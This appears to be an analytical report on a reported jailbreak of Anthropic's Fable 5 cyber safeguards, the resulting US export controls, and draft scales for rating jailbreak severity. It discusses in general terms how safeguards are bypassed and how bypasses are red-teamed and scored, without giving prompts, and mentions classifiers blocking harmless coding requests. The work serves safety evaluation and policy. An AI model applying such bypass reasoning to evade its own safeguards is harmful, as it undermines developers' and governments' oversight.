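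That last claim is too strong. Mythos Preview had far outperformed every public model on ExploitBench, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Anthropic's own defence was more modest, accepting that the underlying model was exceptional but denying that the bypass had unlocked its exceptional capabilities.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had better grounds for an opinion because Anthropic had given her Amazon's report. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order misguided. She argued that the behaviour in the report was very valuable to defenders, and that removing it would make the model worse at defence.

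Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and noted that her fellow signatories had not. The letter is therefore good evidence that defenders wanted the models back, but weak evidence about what Amazon found. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar gave a somewhat different account, saying that many experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted.

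### What Anthropic's comparison establishes

On 30 June, Anthropic published the results of its own tests. It said that every model it tested, including those below, could reproduce the demonstration exploit.

| Result in Amazon's report | Public models that could match it |
|---|---|
| Identifying the same vulnerabilities | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Producing the same demonstration exploit | The same three, plus Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 |

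Haiku 4.5, the weakest model on the list, is the most informative. It did so poorly on ExploitBench that any exploit it can write must be fairly easy, at least once someone has pointed out the flaw. Such an exploit is nothing like the ones that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.8 takes over the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, and it could find the same flaws. The bypass therefore added almost nothing to what a user could learn about these flaws, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards interfered. Moussouris told TechCrunch that models without Fable 5's safeguards often don't refuse such work. She also said that other models could find the bugs in the report. This gives Anthropic's comparison some outside support, but Anthropic had asked for her opinion, and she doesn't describe running the tests herself.

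Exploiting a flaw is usually harder than finding it, yet Anthropic named eight models for the exploit and only three for the search. It may have told the models which flaw to exploit, which would have made that the easier task, or it may have given fewer examples for the search. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, and it doesn't give success rates. If Fable 5 found every flaw on the first attempt and Kimi K2.7 needed twenty attempts, both "could identify" the flaws, but the extra attempts would matter to an attacker searching a large codebase.

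Even so, the comparison is convincing evidence that the bypass was minor if judged only by its outputs. Neither Amazon's published critics nor its supporters have identified a flaw described in the report that only a Mythos-class model could have found.

### What else the bypass might have released

A bypass can allow more than the first thing someone does with it. Suppose a patient gets around the login page of the clinics' booking program and looks up the opening hours. The patient has gained nothing, because the hours are also on the clinic's public website. The firm would still be foolish to call the flaw harmless before checking whether the same trick opens other patients' records.

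Anthropic's comparison shows that the reported outputs were available elsewhere, but testing GPT-5.5 or Haiku 4.5 doesn't show what else Fable 5 would have done. Finding that out requires testing Fable 5 itself, with the same bypass, on tasks that public models fail. Anthropic would be right that the bypass was narrow if Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, but the officials would be right to be alarmed if it came close to Mythos 5.

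Anthropic did say that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". The company is well placed to know, since it can run both models and read the classifiers' records. But it did not say how many harder tasks it had tried, and the number matters. If a bypass fails on all of $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is

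$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 30 failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, which might be enough for a patient attacker. After 300 failures, the upper limit falls to 1 percent.

Anthropic's testing before the launch doesn't settle the matter either, because the testers were not examining Amazon's technique. They spent thousands of hours looking for ways past the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though some came fairly close using a different method. SiliconANGLE reported that on the day Fable 5 came out, the head of the red team at the UK's AISI announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. That progress doesn't make Amazon's bypass any more serious, but it gave officials reason to doubt that the safeguards would keep every determined user away from the underlying model.

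### The missing evidence

An outsider can't settle the dispute, mostly because Amazon's report is unpublished. According to Moussouris's summary, the vulnerabilities in the report included some that already had CVE numbers and others that the researchers had planted. The summary also says that the researchers tested Mythos and Opus alongside Fable 5, so the report may already contain part of the disputed comparison. Nobody has published the number of attempts, failures or false positives for either Amazon's tests or Anthropic's, and no independent group has published a replication of either.

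The government's reasoning is just as hard to examine. Even the text of the order was private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Two days later, four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department for the technical evaluations behind its decision and the names of the people who prepared them. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026) also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

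In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of the model's dissemination and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order.

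The only published account of CAISI's opinion in this case comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A failure of the safeguards prompted the government's order, but its own testers could still have held this opinion, because strong safeguards can have a flaw. The remark is general, though, and was relayed by the company that CAISI was assessing. It also doesn't cover what Amazon's bypass could have reached.

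### Judging by what was shown or by what was reachable

The demonstrated results set a minimum for a bypass's severity. The maximum is everything the model can do without safeguards, which for Fable 5 means the abilities of Mythos 5. In June 2026 the gap between the minimum and the maximum was very large. Anthropic based its argument on the minimum and the administration based its argument on the maximum, so each could be right about its own evidence without answering the other's argument.

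Anthropic's approach lets outsiders check it, if they get the report, and avoids treating every small failure as a catastrophe. Herrera and Nolan found that many AI security experts think all current models can be jailbroken in some way and know of no technical fix. If any bypass counted as full access, a developer could never release a strong model, however good its safeguards were.

However, what a demonstration shows also depends on when the tester stopped. Researchers reporting a problem only need to prove that it exists, and careful ones choose harmless targets, but an attacker would keep going. If a bypass were graded only by its first results, it would look safer the less it had been explored.

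Severity is therefore better measured by what could have been reached, provided that someone tests this instead of assuming the worst. Ninety minutes was too little time for such a test, and a government may have to act before it has the results. In that case, the response should at least match the suspected problem. A short pause for Fable 5 would have been easier to defend than an order that also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a bypass. Those users lost two weeks or more of defensive work because of the order. Only the separate concern about foreign access could justify that loss, and officials never published the evidence for it.

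The end of the episode did not resolve the question either. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but Anthropic says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, much as Moussouris had warned.

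This repair deals with what Amazon showed, but we can infer little from it about other techniques or foreign intelligence services. Yet when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he gave the bureau's new evaluation of the "diversion risks" as the reason, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Three days earlier, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) had said that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, and Lutnick did not explain this in his announcement.

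Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In an emergency, early access may be more useful than the scale. Evaluators who had already measured a model with and without its safeguards would know the most capability a bypass could unlock. Once someone reported a bypass, they could immediately start measuring how much it had unlocked.

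## Scoring how serious a failure of safeguards is

Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's bypass was. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it argued that a shared standard would help developers prioritize jailbreak reports and give governments consistent descriptions of the risk. In July 2026 it published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The idea came from CVSS, the 0-to-10 score for software flaws.

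Developers can't prevent every jailbreak, so they need a way to rank them and tell which ones justify withdrawing a model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

### What the safeguards are supposed to stop

How serious a jailbreak is depends first on what it releases. Anthropic divides the cybersecurity requests that people send to Fable 5 into four categories:

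| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Extortion software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other public models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
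| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, responding to an incident | Allow |

The classifiers also block some requests from the bottom two rows, because Anthropic built in a safety margin that lets through only requests that look clearly safe. Suppose a programmer at the booking firm asks Fable 5 to test the program's encryption and a classifier blocks the request. If the programmer rewords the request and gets it through, the safeguard has failed, but the programmer has gained only help that Anthropic considers low-risk. A scale that counted every bypass equally would score this the same as a bypass that released extortion software.

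### The four axes

Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth measure what it gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon it could become a practical problem. The table's descriptions of ease of weaponization come from Anthropic's earlier outline of the scale, which Resilient Cyber quotes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
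|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | 0: no further | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
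| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score: public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise, but gain concerns expertise in breaking into computers and ease concerns expertise in using AI models. A technique that takes weeks of careful prompting but yields an exploit few professionals could write would score high on gain and low on ease. A technique that works immediately but yields only a beginner's tutorial would score low on gain and high on ease.

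Breadth matters most for attacks with several steps. A criminal who wants to shut down a hospital may need a model's help to break into its network, reach other machines and avoid detection. If the technique for bypassing safeguards works for only one of these tasks, the criminal has to do the others without the model's help.

The scorer adds the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak in one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A critical jailbreak would then be 27 times as serious as a low one if "several" means three, and 125 times as serious if it means five.

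### Rules that override the arithmetic

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. This rule is sensible because an attacker who gains nothing is no more dangerous than before.

Anthropic also scores the capability gain lower if a jailbroken model produces many outputs of which only some work, and choosing between them takes expertise. A jailbroken model that raised false alarms as often as the small models in AISLE's first test would give a novice a long list of suspected flaws and no way to tell which were real. A low success rate may matter less for exploits, because an attacker with a copy of the booking program can run each one to see whether it works.

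The total sets a minimum for the final level. A scorer who thinks the rubric underestimates the danger may raise the level but may never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it, and says there may be others:

- The jailbreak produced something severe enough to require a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
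- No fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental about the model.
- The jailbreak can be combined with other unresolved ones, and the combination is much worse.

Because adjustments can only raise the total, a developer can't dismiss an embarrassing result by citing its own judgement. The drawback is that a scorer can lower a total that is too high only by reconsidering the individual scores. Suppose a well-known technique takes no effort to use and works on dozens of tasks, but helps only complete beginners, and only slightly. Its scores on the other three axes might still raise the total to a level that alarms officials.

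### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a rating changes with the date. In two of its three scenarios, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when nothing else could, and in the third, one finds it today.

In 2021 the capability gain is large, because the jailbreak gives an attacker a way into a huge number of systems that nobody yet knows how to protect. If the technique works only on this one flaw, its breadth is zero, which keeps the total down. But the first reason for raising a level covers discoveries like Log4Shell, so a scorer could still treat the jailbreak as more serious than its total suggests.

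Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0. A CJS level is therefore valid only for the date of the assessment.

### How the scale might have rated Amazon's bypass

If the scale had existed in June, both sides could at least have used it to identify where they disagreed. Anthropic maintained that public models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. If that is the right measure, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0. Administration officials reportedly believed that the bypass unlocked the underlying model's full abilities, which would mean a capability gain at or near 4 and considerable breadth.

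The scale would not have shown who was right, and the rule about zero gain could even have hidden the problem. If a tester tries one easy task, finds that public models can also do it, and records a capability gain of zero, the process ends before anyone has to assess breadth, which requires trying the technique on many different tasks.

Discoverability would have scored zero on either side's account, because Amazon didn't publish the technique. Anthropic gives the lowest score if finding the technique takes months or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. That score seems too low here, because one reporter's secrecy doesn't stop attackers from finding the technique themselves. Amazon's researchers found the bypass within about two days of Fable 5's release, so another skilled team might well have found it too.

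### Does it make sense to add the scores?

The four scores are ordinal, meaning they rank jailbreaks without measuring the distance between them. A capability gain of 4 is worse than one of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding the scores assumes that a point on one axis counts as much as a point on any other.

Consider two invented jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
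|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an expert-level exploit for one flaw, known only to a trusted researcher | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B: moderate help with a few tasks, somewhat easier to find | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A and B start at the same level but call for different responses. For A, the urgent task is to repair the software before anyone else finds the flaw. For B, the developer should probably improve the classifiers. Readers can't see this difference from the total unless the developer also publishes the four scores.

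There is a reasonable defence of adding. Suppose the real risk $R$ is roughly a product: how much an attacker gains ($g$), multiplied by the number of tasks the technique works on ($b$), how readily it leads to a working attack ($w$), and how many attackers can get it ($d$). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log R = \log g + \log b + \log w + \log d$$

If each axis score is roughly the logarithm of one of these quantities, adding the scores is correct because it corresponds to multiplying the quantities. A logarithmic scale also fits Anthropic's intention that each level should be several times worse than the last. The rule about zero gain makes sense too, because a product is zero when any of its factors is zero.

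This defence works only if one more point multiplies the risk by about the same amount on every axis. Nobody has the data to check this yet. For example, going from a confidential technique to a public one might multiply the number of potential attackers by ten thousand, while going from one vulnerability to a handful might multiply the number of targets by five. It is better to use the total to sort reports into rough groups than to treat it as a measurement. The option to raise the level helps with a case like A, but only if someone notices that the total is too low.

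### When the baseline moves

Capability gain is measured relative to a baseline, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even when the jailbroken model's abilities haven't changed. This is more concerning when a stronger model's release raises the baseline than in the Log4Shell example, where defenders learned about the flaw at the same time as scanners became able to detect it.

Fable 5 may be an example. In June, a bypass that unlocked all its abilities would have given attackers capabilities that no public model offered. By December, attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well in AISI's network tests as Mythos 5 (the same underlying model as Fable 5). The same bypass would then score lower for capability gain, even though a small company with a network like those in the tests would be in more danger than in June.

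None of Anthropic's three reasons for raising a level clearly covers this case. The list isn't exhaustive, so a scorer could still raise the level, but would have to explain why an ability everyone already has should count as a gain.

The industry knew about this difficulty before Anthropic drafted the scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared fixed and moving baselines in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), but left open which to use. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline changes with the technology and accounts for what others have released, but it may allow "risk creep", in which each small step looks acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

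A relative measure is still better for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. If a developer receives one report of a bypass that unlocks what any scanner can do and another of a bypass that unlocks a new kind of exploit, its engineers should start with the second. But a low CJS level means only that fixing this jailbreak would achieve little, and a government would be wrong to read it as a sign that attackers are weak.

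### Which tools belong in the baseline?

Anthropic compares a jailbreak with a baseline of tools and information an attacker already has, such as scanners, published exploit tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources". It is hard to decide which capabilities of a public model with safeguards belong in that baseline. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can exploit many known flaws, but not with its default safeguards on. Astra adds nothing to the baseline if we count only what an ordinary customer can get from it, but if we count what a jailbroken Astra could do, almost any jailbreak of another model looks minor.

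The second choice would be circular. Suppose attackers had jailbreaks for both Fable 5 and Astra. Anthropic could rate the Fable 5 jailbreak as a small gain because attackers could also use Astra, and OpenAI could rate the Astra jailbreak as a small gain because they could also use Fable 5, even though the two failures together had given attackers an ability they lacked before.

A developer that picks the comparison models could also find a match by trying enough of them. If each of 20 public models has a 5 percent chance of reproducing a result in a single run, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. The developer could then truthfully report that a public model can reproduce the result, but an attacker who didn't know the answer in advance couldn't rely on any of the 20. A fair baseline therefore needs to include each model's success rate, and Anthropic's comparison for Amazon's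 report only named the models.

Outside researchers have complained about this kind of discretion. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listened to reports from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers. But they disputed the severity, set their own timetables for fixes and did not guarantee that they would act. FAR.AI is a party to these disputes, and a developer may sometimes be right that a report is minor. A published scale would help both sides because researchers could object to a particular score instead of a general assurance.

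The option to raise a level offers some protection against a lenient baseline, but only if someone other than the developer can use it. Anthropic's draft does not specify who decides whether to raise a level.

### The CNAS proposal

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, suggested a different arrangement while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) also proposes four axes, and they overlap with Anthropic's:

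| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks: how dangerous the released content is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere |
| How widely does the technique work? | Breadth: across cyber tasks | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields |
| How long does it keep working? | No separate axis | Depth: one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out itself |
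| How much work is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis, but partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt |

Depth is the most useful addition. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network took more than 15 hours. A jailbreak that works for only one answer could produce an explanation or a short piece of code, but it couldn't keep a model attacking a network for that long. The breadth measure in Anthropic's draft partly captures this, since a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to work on every step of an attack. But a technique can work on many separate questions and still fail during a long task.

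CNAS's definition of universality also covers jailbreaks that unlock help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity, so it would leave out part of the danger from such a jailbreak. The narrower scope makes scoring easier, because a security specialist can judge the results without knowing biology.

The proposals differ more in who does the work. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process. They would receive each jailbreak report, reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, try it on other companies' models, judge the severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what to publish. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The government's response would depend on the severity, ranging from having the developer fix the jailbreak to cutting off public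 access.

Testing variants of a safeguard failure and running the same tests on other models would address two weaknesses of a scale that developers apply themselves. The variants would show whether the first result was the worst one, and the other models would provide a baseline that the affected developer hadn't chosen. This testing would require skilled staff and far more time than the 90 minutes Anthropic got in June.

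CNAS doesn't combine its axes into a single number, which avoids the problem of adding ordinal scores. But two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about what to do.

### From one company's draft to an industry proposal

Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style system in November 2026, which rates jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft. The Forum therefore kept the principle that severity depends on what an attacker gains. It still needs to choose a baseline, a choice it had called an open question the year before.

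The Forum's backing could make such a scale more widely useful. The Forum had six members in June, according to its executive director (Meserole, 2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and OpenAI were not among the partners Anthropic named when announcing its draft. If all six used one scale, which membership doesn't commit them to do, a government could compare a jailbreak of Fable 5 with one of GPT-6 Astra without translating between two companies' terms.

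Moonshot and Z.ai are not members. A jailbreak scale is of little use for their open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. But each time one of them releases a better model, the baseline rises and every later jailbreak of a closed model looks less serious.

Resilient Cyber argues that the companies whose models have the jailbreaks shouldn't own the scale, because they would have the same credibility problem as software vendors who scored their own flaws. It suggests moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP already has a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers manipulated training data and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. The article's author and Anthropic are both founding members of that project, so the move would reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

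### Lessons from CVSS

CVSS gave vendors, security teams and regulators a common language for severity, but its simple score has also been misused. For years, US federal agencies set patch deadlines largely by CVSS base scores, which do not measure risk. According to Resilient Cyber, one study found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, while the third version of EPSS, which predicts attacks, could achieve the same coverage with an eighth of the work. CISA has since issued a directive that replaces the CVSS-based deadlines with SSVC, which produces a decision instead of a number.

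A CJS level should indicate risk somewhat better than a CVSS base score, because it reflects how easily attackers can obtain and use the technique. But neither reflects the setting in which the affected system is used. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a jailbreak that works on both a customer service chatbot and an agent that can make changes to a company's live servers. The possible damage is very different in the two cases. Few organisations adjust CVSS scores to their own circumstances, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't do so for jailbreaks either.

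Scorers also disagree about the severity of software flaws, even though CVSS has detailed instructions and decades of use, as when maintainers downgraded ratings Claude had given. Scoring a jailbreak on the CJS axes takes at least as much judgement, and scorers have far fewer past cases to compare it with. Two honest teams could easily differ by a level, which by Anthropic's definition means one considers the jailbreak several times more serious than the other does.

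CVSS limits the damage from disagreements over scores by requiring every published score to come with its vector. The equivalent for a jailbreak would be to publish the four axis scores, the date, the models and tools in the baseline, and any reason for raising the level. These details would matter most if a government tied a suspension to a particular level, because a dispute over a single point could then decide whether millions of people lose access to a model.
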